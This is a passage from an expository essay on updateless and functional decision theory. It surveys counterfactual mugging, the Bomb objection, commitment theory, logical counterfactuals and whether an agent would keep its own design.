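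One explanation starts from the fact that people choose a decision theory before they meet most of the problems they will apply it to. An agent who now follows CDT or EDT can ask which procedure would give its future self the best results, as estimated now, and it will choose something close to UDT. It would not switch back when Omega arrived, because it would then judge the payment by the updateless standard. An EDT agent could instead ask which procedure gives the best results in each situation after updating, and it would choose EDT again. But that test assumes the standard it is supposed to test, and any procedure can pass such a test.

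This is a good argument for preparing to pay in future games, and the critics mostly accept it, but they are asking about a game in which the coin has already landed. Defenders can concede something here, because UDT does not always require payment. If the agent's prior includes the fact that the coin landed tails, paying has an expected value of −$100 under that prior, and an updateless agent refuses. An agent that begins to reason only after hearing the result might have such a prior. So one refusal need not be a mistake, although an agent that kept refusing in every new game would earn less on average than one that paid.

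A related argument concerns a builder who will receive whatever an agent earns, and who thinks there is a 1% chance that Omega will play this game with it. Designing the agent to pay if it loses adds 0.01 × $4,950 = $49.50 to the builder's expected earnings. The builder can reach this conclusion by ordinary causal reasoning about the future. However, this gives a motive only to the builder, and the objection was about the agent's motive. Defenders answer that a person who thinks about decisions in the abstract is in much the same position as a builder, since the conclusions will shape that person's later choices. That seems right for anyone who does this thinking before the coin lands.

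Following the plan is harder to accept when the stakes are higher. Suppose Omega asks for the agent's hand after tails and would have saved its life after heads. Many people who would give up $100 would refuse to give up the hand. Defenders of the plan sometimes compare this with a friendship in which each person would risk great harm to save the other, and one must now lose a hand to save the other's life. Giving up the hand seems admirable in that case, but it saves a friend who actually exists, so the comparison doesn't challenge the premise that giving Omega the hand benefits nobody.

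### A bomb in the left-hand box

The philosopher William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a case with a much larger loss. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. Left contains a bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn slowly to death. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of the agent and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion times, and she left a note explaining that she predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life, and will never face another prediction.

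MacAskill's objection rests on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, according to which an agent that is certain of the state of the world and the outcome of each act should choose the act with the highest utility. The agent in Bomb is certain that Left means death and Right means losing $100, but FDT recommends Left. MacAskill concludes that FDT is wrong. UDT also recommends Left, so the objection applies to it too.

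To calculate the prior values, let D be the dollar value of the loss from burning to death, and suppose the predictor predicted what the agent would do on seeing the bomb. If there is no bomb, the agent takes Left and pays nothing.

| Policy on seeing the bomb | Predictor right | Predictor wrong (probability 10⁻²⁴) | Prior value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take Right | −$100 | $0 | About −$100 |
| Take Left | $0 | −D | −10⁻²⁴ × D |

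Taking Left has the higher prior value unless D is more than about $10²⁶. If death counts as a loss of $1 billion, the policy of taking Left has an expected cost of a quadrillionth of a dollar. Once the agent updates on the bomb, it is choosing between losing $100 and losing $1 billion.

Bomb has the same structure as the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where the updateless agent declines a visible $1,000 and so already violates Guaranteed Payoffs. Bomb raises the known loss from $1,000 to the agent's life and reduces the benefit of the policy to $100. It tests whether someone who will accept a small known loss for the sake of a good policy will also accept an enormous one. CDT and EDT agents both take Right, so the case separates the question of updatelessness from the dispute about causal and evidential dependence.

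Demski replies to MacAskill that taking Left is optimal under the probabilities that define the problem. He thinks that anyone who states a decision problem should be able to explain how agents come to be in it, and that one should then judge a policy over that whole process. Of a trillion trillion agents who would take Left, about one burns and the rest save $100. Some defenders of taking Left compare the unlucky agent to a gambler who took an excellent bet, lost despite huge odds in his favor, and now complains that the bet was irrational. But the gambler gets the bad news after placing the bet, while the agent sees the bomb before taking a box, which is why MacAskill thinks the news should matter.

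MacAskill also offers a more everyday counterexample. An agent initially believed that it preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has since tasted both and found that it prefers hummus. He argues that the agent should choose avocado if it judges by its prior. Demski correctly answers that the best policy by the prior is to take whichever turns out to taste better, which here means hummus. As with Ann's bet, the counterexample works only against an agent that compares single acts by its prior.

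Bomb is also ambiguous, as a comment on MacAskill's critique points out, because he does not specify what the simulated agent sees. Suppose it sees an empty Left box. The agent can then plan to take Left when it is empty and Right when it contains a bomb. The simulation takes Left, so the predictor leaves the bomb out unless she errs, and if she errs, the agent loses only $100. This policy has a prior value of −$10⁻²², which is better than that of either policy in the table. An updateless agent that sees the bomb therefore takes Right, so MacAskill's objection does not apply in this case.

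If the simulation sees a bomb, an agent that sees one cannot tell whether it is the simulation. A purely selfish agent might reason that it should take Right, because Left would kill it if it is real, and if it is the simulation, it will end whichever box it takes. UDT cannot accommodate this kind of selfishness, because its utility function ranges over histories of the world and does not specify which person in a history is "me". According to the comment, this is a real obstacle to applying UDT to human beings, who plausibly have such values. Another reader replied that even a selfish person would want to be bound to Left before opening their eyes. The answer was that taking Right is still rational for a person who was not bound in this way.

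Intuitions about the case may also depend on doubts that the description rules out. Suppose the agent's prior allows some chance *q* that the note is a hoax and that the bomb would have been there whatever the agent was going to do. A policy of taking Left then has an expected loss of about *q* × D. If D is $1 billion, this exceeds $100 once *q* is above one in ten million. Most people would think a hoax more likely than that, so with an ordinary person's prior even an updateless agent would take Right. MacAskill can stipulate that there is no hoax, but it is hard to be sure that the possibility doesn't still contribute to one's horror at taking Left.

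### Whether doing well makes an act rational

Advocates of FDT and UDT often argue that because agents who follow these theories end up richer in Newcomb's problem and suffer less blackmail, what they do must be rational. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz rejects this inference in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and later published his reasons for disagreeing with it. His argument can be set out as follows.

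1. Whether an act is rational depends on how it compares with the other acts open to the agent in its situation.
2. An agent cannot choose how it came to be in that situation.
3. The success of a type of agent depends partly on which situations agents of that type get into.

It follows that a type of agent can do well overall even though the act that distinguishes it is irrational.

Schwarz's example is a blackmailer who demands a single payment of $1 to keep quiet about something that would ruin the victim. The blackmailer is extremely reliable at predicting who will pay, and the victim will never be in such a position again. Schwarz thinks the victim would be insane to refuse. Someone known to refuse probably wouldn't have received the threat, but this victim has, and "not being blackmailed" is not one of the options.

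The prior values here have the same form as in Bomb. Suppose the blackmailer misjudges a victim with probability ε and threatens only those he expects to pay. A payer expects to lose (1 − ε) × $1, and a refuser expects to lose ε times the cost of ruin. If ruin costs $1,000,000, refusing is the better policy only when ε is below about one in a million. Against a blackmailer who is right 99% of the time, an updateless victim would pay the dollar. The disagreement with Schwarz therefore arises only when the prediction is extremely accurate or the demand is large compared with the harm.

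Schwarz also questions whether FDT agents do better. Anyone already facing the blackmailer, or already looking at two full transparent boxes, does better by following CDT. FDT agents do better only if the comparison includes their chance of getting into each situation. He agrees that including this can make sense, but then the result depends on the world the agents are in. For example, if someone punishes agents for following FDT, an engineer would be wise to build a different kind of agent.

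One of his cases is harder for FDT. A person must decide whether to have a child, knows that having one would make their own life miserable, and prefers a miserable life to never having existed. The person has reason to think that their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT prescribed not having children, the person might well never have been born, so a person who follows FDT has the child and is miserable.

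Suppose, using invented numbers, that never existing is worth 0, a miserable life 1 and a good life 10, and that the father made the same choice as the child with probability 0.95. The policy of having a child is then worth 0.95 × 1 = 0.95, and the policy of not having one is worth 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. But given that the person exists, having a child is worth 1 and not having one is worth 10. FDT agents score higher only if one counts people who were never born as zero. Schwarz says he can see no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better. Armstrong's point about insurance also applies here, since the person deciding already exists.

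A commenter on Schwarz's post replied that the situations in which CDT agents do better are impossible if prediction is perfect and rare if it is nearly perfect. Schwarz accepted that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. He preferred to test a theory by its results over a wide range of decision problems, however those problems arose, and by that test selfish CDT agents generally do better. He added that he could not prove his test is the right one. His opponents cannot prove theirs either, because choosing either test already settles whether an agent's chance of getting into a problem should count.

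Schwarz offers another way to get some of the benefits. A person with a strong sense of pride, who would rather be ruined than submit, will refuse to pay a blackmailer and will seldom be blackmailed. A prisoner who cares about her twin's sentence as much as her own will cooperate with her twin. Both can do this while following CDT, because their preferences differ from those of the selfish agents in the usual examples. Schwarz would build an agent of this kind for a world like ours. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such problems practically never come up.

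MacAskill distinguishes a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure. In chess, checkmate is the criterion for winning, but a player who thought only about checkmate would lose to one who followed good rules about openings and the value of rooks. He proposes judging acts, characters and rules by their causal consequences, a view he calls global CDT. On this view, it can be right to become someone who cooperates in prisoner's dilemmas even though defecting is the right act in each one. In an exchange in *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, one side maintains that decision theory is about which decisions are wise, not which dispositions are desirable, and the other replies that this wins the argument by definition.

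### The agent as a rule-follower

Some writers keep the updateless verdicts but explain them differently. McAllister considers what an updateless agent could be thinking when it hands Omega the money. It might regard all possible worlds as equally real, in which case it loses $100 in one world to gain $10,000 in another. It might believe that only one world is actual and still care about what would have happened in the others. McAllister develops a third possibility, in which the agent cares only about the actual world, and only about whether its act there is right. An act is right if it scores highest on a fixed function that the builder installed.

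On this reading, the agent resembles a deontologist, who judges acts by whether they accord with duty and not by their results. The installed function still contains numbers that look like probabilities, but they no longer express what the agent believes. The agent can be certain that the coin landed tails and still pay, because paying is the right thing to do and it wants only to do what is right.

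McAllister concludes that nobody can really mug such an agent. Money only stands in for what an agent values, and a true counterfactual mugging would ask the agent to give up some of that. This agent can't, because doing the right act has already given it everything it wanted.

The reading answers the known-loss objection by changing what the agent values, so that the agent has not suffered a loss. Schwarz does much the same when he gives a blackmail victim a sense of pride. The reading works as a description of a machine whose builder had good reasons for choosing its utility function, but it is less useful to a person who has just seen tails, wants the $100, and is wondering whether to adopt the rule. McAllister offers it as a way of picturing the agent and does not claim that it justifies UDT. It also applies only where the utility function splits into separate probabilities and utilities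 for each world, which Dai's theory does not require.

### Commitment theory

Schmied (2026), in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, bases the duty on the agent's relation to its own past rather than on its utility function. He suggests that academic decision theorists have been studying which choices are rational, while LessWrong writers have been working on a different subject, commitment theory, which would be about how people should bind their future selves, even to choices that will then be irrational.

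Schmied's central idea is a "great commitment" to do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. Someone who has made this commitment refuses a blackmailer and pays the driver who rescued them from the desert. FDT recommends the same acts, but Schmied does not need to call them rational or claim that the agent can affect the past. He describes the motive as something like loyalty to one's past self.

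Schmied tests the idea on a cleaner version of Bomb. The agent can see the bomb, the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing one, and the alternative is a box that covers the living room in glitter. He imagines the agent panicking, weeping and reaching for the glitter, but finding that it cannot choose it. The agent takes the bomb because a one in a trillion trillion risk of death was worth taking to avoid several hours of cleaning. He admits that it is an open question whether anyone could really do this.

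Schmied calls the great commitment tautologically good, but this is true only of the part about committing now to whatever it is good to commit to now. His wording also covers what it *would have been* good to commit to earlier. A CDT agent sees no gain in binding itself to satisfy a prediction already made, as in the case of the predictor who reads DNA at birth. Schmied thinks this hardly matters for human beings, since nobody has been predicting them accurately enough for the problem to arise. His reply covers most practical cases but does not make the wider commitment a tautology.

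One reader, Dai, did not want to give up the word "rational". He wanted to rule out a better account, on which people simply do the rational thing at all times, before conceding that they should force their future selves to be irrational. Schmied answered that rationality might have two facets, and that he meant the new framing mainly to get people to agree on smaller claims first. He does not think the framing ultimately succeeds, because he expects any full justification to run into metaphysical questions about other possible worlds.

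Another reader wrote a different ending for the bomb story, in which the agent concludes that its commitment must have been weaker than it thought. A calculation supports this conclusion. Suppose the agent had given itself a one in a million chance of losing its nerve and taking the glitter. The predictor would almost certainly have planted the bomb if the agent was going to lose its nerve, but there was only a 10⁻²⁴ chance of a bomb if it was going to hold firm. On seeing the bomb, the agent should therefore give odds of about 10¹⁸ to 1 that it will take the glitter. This suggests that anyone who really found themselves in this position would have been mistaken about how committed they were, though it doesn't settle what they ought to do.

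In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni worries more generally about confusing intentions with commitments. Someone who only intends to pay can still decide not to when the time comes, and may not get the benefits of a real commitment. Schmied's comparison with a person who resolves to get up early and then does so shows that resolutions sometimes work, but not that someone would keep a resolution after seeing a bomb, or that a predictor would expect them to.

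### Older theories of plans

In 1990, Edward McClennen defended *resolute choice*, the view that it can be rational to carry out a plan even when doing so has become locally harmful. David Gauthier and Michael Bratman developed related theories. Meacham notes that these theories require the agent to have made an earlier plan or commitment. A resolute agent who had agreed to Omega's game before the toss would have a reason to pay, but Nesov's agent has no such plan.

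Meacham's own rule does not require the earlier plan. He begins with a case from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, over two minutes. The first piece is worth 1/2 to her, the next 1/4, and so on, but if she accepts infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10 units. Each piece is worth taking whatever she does about the others, because one more piece never turns a finite number into an infinite one. So she takes them all and ends with 1 − 10 = −9. If she had bound herself to stop after a hundred pieces, she would have had almost the whole apple and stayed in Eden.

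The three philosophers reply that Eve would have been fine if she could have bound herself. Meacham objects that this would be a different decision problem, with more options, and that doing well in it does not excuse a bad result in the original. He proposes "cohesive decision theory", under which an agent performs the act it would have bound itself to if it could. The agent finds this act by comparing complete strategies using its initial probabilities and utilities.

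Meacham's cohesive rule is very close to UDT, and he had already replied to the complaint that a reasonable agent should act on what it believes now. If "reasonable" means maximizing expected utility with current probabilities, the complaint assumes the theory it is meant to defend. If the critic wants a reason to accept the cohesive rule, Meacham answers that it gives better verdicts in cases like Eve's. That is a fair answer, but it makes the rule depend on intuitions about cases, and Bomb then counts against it. Meacham himself lists some unwelcome results. Under the rule, for example, an alcoholic who will probably drink if she goes to a bar should go anyway, because the best strategy is to go and stay sober, and the rule takes no account of her chance of failing to follow it.

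Eve's problem also differs from that of the agent facing Omega because she gets no new information between one piece and the next. Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* discusses other cases of this sort, in which an agent can rationally choose a plan but, under some forms of CDT, cannot rationally carry it out. In another post, Schwarz describes a plan that maximizes expected utility and that the agent is sure it will follow, but he thinks the agent should not follow it. In his view, the best available plan can include steps that are not rational.

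The philosopher Brian Hedden challenges the authority of past plans in *Time-slice rationality*. He argues that what is rational for a person at a moment depends on that moment alone, so two stages of one life should be evaluated for rationality as if they were two different people. In *Reasons without Humans*, Lenman quotes the two claims that make up the view. One is that all requirements of rationality apply at a single time. The other is that a person's beliefs about their own attitudes at other times should play the same role as their beliefs about other people's attitudes.

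If Hedden is right, a plan I made yesterday has no more authority over me than a plan a stranger made for me. This is a serious problem for resolute choice and for Schmied's loyalty to a past self, but less of a problem for UDT. An updateless agent can work out the best policy entirely in the present, using a prior it need never have actually believed, and Meacham gives a version of his own rule that depends only on the agent's present attitudes. Hedden's view also removes one argument against UDT, because it conflicts with the principle that a rational agent must revise its earlier probabilities by updating. But his view does not show that the agent may ignore what it knows. A critic can still insist that an act is rational only if it is best given the agent's present evidence, so UDT needs some other reason for using the prior.

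### Which disagreements are about words

When an agent can still bind itself before the prediction and the toss, MacAskill, Schwarz, Armstrong and the defenders of UDT can all recommend becoming an agent who pays. If the binding works, the agent pays. Dai would call this a rational act, and MacAskill would call it an irrational act that comes from a rational disposition. That part of the dispute is about the word "rational", and Schmied's proposal could settle it by giving each side its own term.

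The same proposal cannot settle what an unprepared agent should do after tails. With an ordinary prior, an updateless agent pays, while an agent who follows Armstrong or Schwarz keeps the $100. Schmied thinks MacAskill's global CDT fails for the same reason. If the coin was always going to land tails, good results after heads cannot count in favour of a disposition once the agent has seen how it landed. Under commitment theory, a person who made the great commitment years ago is bound to pay, even if they never imagined Omega, but someone who never made it has no clear reason to pay.

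Some of the disagreement about whether to take the box that will kill the agent in Bomb is about values. A person who cares only about the individual now looking at the bomb has a reason to take Right that no utility function over whole histories can express, while someone who cares equally about every copy of themselves, or about what would have happened if things had gone differently, may see a reason to take Left. These two people could agree on every probability in the problem and on the meaning of "rational" and still take different boxes.

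## Handling mathematical facts and unforeseen observations

People who disagree about whether to pay Omega still agree on which policy has the highest prior value, because the calculation takes one line of arithmetic. In a larger problem, the agent may be unable to finish the calculation, and it may discover things along the way that are relevant to what it should do.

Suppose an agent chooses between two acts in each of ten rounds and sees one of two signals after each choice. Depending on the signals so far, it can face 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 situations, so it has 2¹⁰²³ policies to compare, a 308-digit number. It also needs to know what each policy would lead to, which could depend on what the policy prescribes in all of those situations if predictors are present. In *UDT1.01*, a series of posts on adapting UDT to limited computing power, Diffractor (2024) complains that discussions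 of UDT usually put all this information in the prior without explaining how the agent got it.

A standard prior also assigns probability 1 to every mathematical truth, including those that would take centuries to compute. A real agent has *logical uncertainty*, meaning it is unsure of facts that follow from what it knows but that it hasn't computed. It can reduce this uncertainty just by thinking. Under UDT, an agent chooses its plan without using what it observes, but it isn't obvious whether it should also ignore what it learns by thinking.

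### A digit of pi instead of a coin

In the logical version of counterfactual mugging, Omega looks up the 10,000th decimal digit of pi instead of tossing a coin. If the digit is even, Omega asks for $100. If it is odd, Omega pays $10,000, but only to an agent that would have handed over the $100 on finding it even. An agent that can't yet compute the digit gives each possibility a probability of 0.5, so a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950, as before. The agent then computes the digit and finds that it is 8.

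An agent that pays after tails can at least say that the coin might have landed heads. Here the agent can prove that the $10,000 was never available, so to keep to the plan it must still give weight to a case it knows is contradictory.

A LessWrong post, *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, argues for paying anyway. Imagine an AI that has to write a program to play the game for it. The AI can't compute the digit, but the program will be able to, and the AI keeps any winnings. Only the program's decision to pay or refuse when asked matters, so writing it amounts to accepting or declining a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. The AI should accept. But a program that updated on its own proof that the digit is even would refuse to pay, so the AI needs to build in a permanent "logical prior" over mathematical statements. The program would then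 have to keep paying even if the digit became as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. The post calls this conclusion startling and asks whether it can be avoided.

The AI in this story has a definite moment of ignorance, when it writes the program, but most agents don't. For a coin toss, the prior is what the agent believed before the toss. The digit was always 8, so the agent can only ask when in its own thinking it learned this, and the answer depends on how fast it computes and what it computed first. Armstrong's example of 17 × 19 shows how arbitrary this can be, since one person sees the product at once and another has to work it out on paper.

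Having the agent choose its plan at the start of its thinking doesn't help, because a plan based on its earliest beliefs would be arbitrary. A *logical inductor* is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. After running for a while, it will assign a probability of about 10% to some distant digit of pi being 7. But Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) point out in *Understanding Trust* that its earliest beliefs can be almost anything, because it has not had time to make them coherent.

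One reply to *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* proposes treating a fact like a coin toss only if it is harder to prove than simple statements about what the agent will do. An agent would have worked out that 1 = 1 before it could commit to anything, so even a CDT agent would not have committed to paying, and it is unclear why a UDT agent should pay. This separates easy facts from hard ones but doesn't settle how hard a fact has to be to be treated like a coin toss. Another reader concludes that the agent should keep its money, arguing that UDT works because an ordinary observation only locates the agent within a fixed set of worlds. A proof gives the agent information about the set itself, which changes the value of every policy, and UDT has no rule for choosing between the old values and the new ones.

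The game may also not make sense. The 10,001st digit of pi is 5. If Omega uses that digit, it should pay only an agent who would hand over $100 after verifying that the digit is even. No correct check could find that it is even, so there seems to be no fact about what the agent would do after such a finding.

Omega could edit a copy of the agent's program so that the step that tests the digit returns "even", and then run the copy. This gives a clear answer if the program tests the digit in only one place. But a program might compute the digit by several methods, or in a disguised form that the edit misses, and the copy would still compute that the digit is odd. Two agents that always act alike could then receive different payments because they calculate differently. Other facts, such as 1 being odd, are too deeply involved in a program's workings to edit, and it is hard to say what any program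 would do if they were false.

A cleaner version of the game avoids false digits. At first nobody can compute the digit, and Omega estimates the probability *p* that the agent will later pay $1 if the digit turns out to be odd. Then everyone becomes able to compute it. If the digit is even, Omega pays the agent $10 with probability *p*. If it is odd, the agent chooses whether to pay the $1. An agent that is sure to pay can expect 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = $4.50, and one that is sure to refuse can expect nothing. This version is meaningful because Omega only has to make an ordinary forecast, but it assumes a time when nobody knew the digit. Under UDT, the agent should pay if the problem includes such a time, but there is no agreed solution for problems without one.

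### Taking $5 when $10 is on offer

Logical uncertainty also causes trouble at step 4 of the procedure, where the agent works out what it would get by following each policy. The agent is a fixed program that returns one output for a given input, so returning any other output is mathematically impossible. A *logical counterfactual* is a claim about what would follow if it did. In 2015, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* named logical counterfactuals as a promising research subject.

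*Embedded Agency* illustrates the difficulty with the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It knows its own source code and the code of its small universe, which pays out the value of the bill the agent takes. Suppose it also knows that it will take the $10. The probability that it takes the $5 is then zero, so calculating an expected value conditional on taking the $5 requires dividing zero by zero.

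An agent could use proofs instead of probabilities. Demski and Garrabrant describe one that spends a long time looking for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the $5 I get *x*, and if I take the $10 I get *y*". If it finds one in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Given enough time to search, the agent always takes the $5, even though this procedure looks safe.

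The problem comes from the sentence P, "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". In logic, a sentence of the form "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false.

1. Suppose there is a proof of P.
2. The agent searches for long enough to find it. Since 5 is greater than 0, it takes the $5.
3. The universe pays $5, so the first half of P is true. The agent does not take the $10, so the second half is true as well, because its "if" part is false.
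4. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this much by going through steps 1 to 3 itself.
5. According to Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, anyone who can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P.
6. So there is a proof of P, and the agent finds it and takes the $5.

The agent's reasoning is valid, but P is true only because the agent acts on it. Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious* proof. The agent can't discover the problem by thinking longer, because further thought only confirms P.

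The agent might do better if it searched through proofs from shortest to longest and acted on the first one that gave the payoffs of both acts. In this universe it would take the $10, because the correct payoffs are very easy to prove. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they don't get much longer as the universe becomes harder to predict. If the universe's code were more complicated but did exactly the same thing, the agent could find a spurious proof first.

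Another idea is to make the agent slightly unsure of what it will do. This avoids the division by zero but can still produce absurd expectations. Suppose an agent nearly always takes the left path and knows that it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It will expect going right to end badly, because that would be a sign of damage, so it will keep going left.

*Epsilon-exploration* forces the agent to occasionally try each act at random. As long as the agent can't predict when this will happen, it gets real evidence about acts it would otherwise avoid. But doing something once at random can have different consequences from doing it as a rule. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer might overlook the possibility of one random theft, but would never hire an agent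 whose policy was to steal. An agent that learned about stealing from its random thefts would therefore misjudge the consequences of stealing as a policy.

Limiting proof length partly solves the problem for facts like the digits of pi. Suppose the trillionth digit is even, and we want to know what an agent would do if it were odd. We add the statement that the digit is odd to our axioms and look for a proof about what the agent does. Since anything follows from a contradiction, we count only proofs much shorter than the shortest proof that the digit is even. Two different acts can't both pass this test, because combining their proofs would give a short proof that the digit is even. The method therefore gives at most one answer for a remote digit, and no answer for a fact that is easy to prove.

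There is still no general theory of logical counterfactuals. Demski and colleagues offer only conjectures about how an agent with limited computing power could reason sensibly about acts it might take.

### An agent that can simulate its predictor

In the usual Newcomb's problem, the predictor has far more computing power than the agent. Gary Drescher, who also devised the transparent version, proposed a case where the predictor has less. The agent can run the predictor's program and learn its prediction before choosing.

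An agent that simulates the predictor learns the prediction as a mathematical fact. With the prediction fixed, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, so the agent takes both. The predictor isn't powerful enough to simulate the agent, but it can work out by general reasoning that the agent will learn the prediction and take both boxes, whatever the prediction is. So it leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. An agent too weak to run the simulation might have recognized that the prediction depended on its policy, taken one box and received $1,000,000.

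UDT would avoid this loss if the agent chose its policy before working out the prediction. But searching over policies takes a long calculation, during which a powerful agent may simulate the predictor. To choose well, the agent would have to be *logically updateless*, or able to choose a policy without using some of the mathematical facts it had already proved.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* treats updatelessness about mathematical facts as an unsolved problem for agents that get their probabilities from logical inductors. The other obstacle is reasoning sanely about acts the agent does not take, as in the five-and-ten problem. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* asks whether solving the second problem would also solve the first. If the agent had a trustworthy theory of logical counterfactuals, it could prove what it would have earned with a different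 strategy and trust that result over its own estimates. The post offers this only as a somewhat plausible substitute for updatelessness.

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* suggests a more direct method. The agent runs a logical inductor for a short time and uses its probabilities to choose a policy. The agent then runs the inductor for much longer and uses what it learns only as the policy allows. In Drescher's case, the short run should end before the agent can compute the prediction. If the agent's early beliefs correctly link the prediction to its policy, it will choose to take one box whatever the longer run reveals.

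That would get the agent its million, but someone has to decide when the agent should stop. If it stops too soon, its beliefs may be too poor to reveal the link. If it continues too long, it will already know the prediction. The post expresses doubt that the method provides the kind of insight one would want from a real solution.

*A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains why a *universal inductor* lacks the kind of ignorance about mathematical facts that an updateless agent would need. The inductor is uncertain about which mathematical theory describes its world, but this does not make it uncertain about a distant digit of pi. A short program can generate the digits of pi, while a sequence that matches pi for a very long time and then departs from it is more complicated and so gets a lower probability. A powerful universal inductor that has seen enough of the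 early digits will therefore predict the later ones, even if it has no information that they are digits of pi.

### When to defer to an earlier self

The plans considered so far assign an act to every observation the agent might make. *Embedded Agency* objects that a real agent has to be able to think of new possibilities, so its earlier self can't have known enough to make all its decisions.

Diffractor calls an observation *plannable* if the agent could have written down a response to it in advance, and *unplanned* if it could not or did not. Signals from the outside world are usually plannable. The results of the agent's own calculations, such as how much it gains overall from a habit of keeping secrets, are usually unplanned, even though they also affect what it does.

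If the agent tried to include the results of its calculations in its plan, the plan would have to cover every combination of outside signal and calculated result. Filling it in would require further calculations, whose results would not be in the plan. The agent will always have to respond to some things as they come up, so Diffractor asks when it should still act on its earlier self's beliefs.

The usual argument for leaving a decision to the later self is that the later self knows more. Ann's bet, for example, was worth $5 if she had to answer before the toss and $15 if she could wait to see the coin. The exceptions are when the earlier self expects the later one to misjudge the effects of its acts, and when an opponent can see a commitment made now but is too simple-minded to predict what the later self will do. In the second case, only an early commitment will influence the opponent.

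UDT1.01 divides the effects of an act into three main kinds and evaluates each with the beliefs of a different self.

- For effects on the agent's future, it uses the agent's present beliefs.
- For effects on the agent's past, such as a driver's decision to rescue a hitchhiker who will pay, it uses the beliefs of the past self who was affected.
- For effects on branches that did not happen, such as Omega's payment after heads, it uses the beliefs of the latest self who could have made a commitment and did not yet know which way things would go.

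A more recent self would be no use for branches that did not happen, because it would already know that the coin had landed tails and see no reason to care about heads. An earlier self would prefer to wait for more information before committing. The agent can't rely on its self in the other branch either, because that self had no power to bind it and there may be no fact about what it would have believed if the digits of pi had been different.

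UDT1.01 also includes a correction for mistakes that the earlier self expected the later one to make. The agent adds up all these effects, so it can break a plan if the stakes it faces are much greater than its earlier self expected. In Diffractor's example, an agent that made a promise with one life at stake may break it to save the world, though it should look for an easy way to save the world and keep the promise.

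In the game with a digit of pi, this rule favours the beliefs the agent held at the last moment when it could have committed and had not yet computed the digit. This is a definite proposal about which moment counts as "before", although that moment may be hard to identify in a real agent.

UDT1.01 also requires less information than a search over policies. For each situation, the agent needs only an estimate of how its act affects the expected utility of its earlier selves, not how it affects every other situation. The number of estimates still grows exponentially with the number of rounds, but much more slowly than the number of policies.

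Diffractor's main result is that, whatever an agent currently does in response to a plannable observation, it can expect to gain at least as much by mixing in a little UDT1.01 as by mixing in the same amount of any other algorithm. The series offers a partial solution, because the proof rests on assumptions that Diffractor calls "concerningly strong" and UDT1.01 did not work when Diffractor tried to use a logical inductor to supply its beliefs. The series also appears unfinished. It was to have ten posts, with an algorithm in the eighth, but in December 2025 its page listed only five.

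Infra-Bayesianism, the theory behind the Newcomb-playing program described earlier, keeps an agent's earlier and later selves in agreement by changing how the agent updates. The agent considers a set of possible environments and plans for the worst of them. After an observation, it updates its expectations as usual, but it also records how likely that observation was and how much expected utility came from the cases in which it did not occur. An ordinary Bayesian discards both numbers. Because the agent keeps them, it prefers the act it would have planned before the observation. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Vanessa Kosoy claimed that infra-Bayesianism basically solves Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging and similar cases. That is a strong claim, and it concerns problems with a clear list of observations. The agent still has to know what it would do in situations it is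 not in, and this way of updating does not specify how to treat a proof about pi.

### Whether an agent would keep its own design

An agent that can rewrite itself will follow a decision theory only as long as it wants to. A CDT agent that expects to face Newcomb's problem would change itself into a one-boxer if it could. UDT is supposed to remove the need for such changes, but when Demski and colleagues wrote *Understanding Trust*, they knew of no published theorem showing that it does.

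A set of properties *tiles* if an agent with those properties is not motivated to change them, so that they repeat over time like the pattern on a tiled floor. In this framework, an agent is a series of moments, with one decision at each. An earlier moment trusts a later one if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the later one.

Demski and colleagues prove four results in a model where a self-modifying act fixes in advance how the agent will respond to some other observation. Every such act has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but changes nothing in the agent. For example, if a robot can alter its circuits with a soldering iron, it can also pretend to do so. So for any policy that includes self-modification, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without it.

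| Version of UDT | Assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| UDT 1.1 | Utility depends only on outward behaviour | The agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy |
| UDT 1.0 | Utility depends only on outward behaviour, and the agent's separate choices never fail to coordinate | It never strictly prefers a self-modifying act |
| UDT 1.0 | The agent knows its decision rule and estimates the value of its other choices accurately, with limits on self-modification and coordination problems | It never strictly prefers a self-modifying act |
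| UDT 1.0, in an appendix | Similar, with different conditions on accuracy and coordination | It never strictly prefers a self-modifying act |

UDT 1.1, which searches over whole policies, provably gains nothing by modifying itself if utility depends only on outward behaviour. A self-modifying policy is then worth exactly as much as one that behaves the same way without self-modifying. The assumption rules out worlds where an agent gets less utility for using one programming language instead of another. Some assumption like this is necessary, because otherwise an agent could lose utility just for keeping its design.

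Demski and colleagues don't find this result very satisfying. An agent using UDT 1.1 makes all its choices in a single calculation, so it never has to trust a decision it will make later. No powerful agent could carry out that calculation. They want results that satisfy the *Vingean Principle*, which requires that an agent be able to trust a later self whose acts it can't predict, based on general facts about how that self decides.

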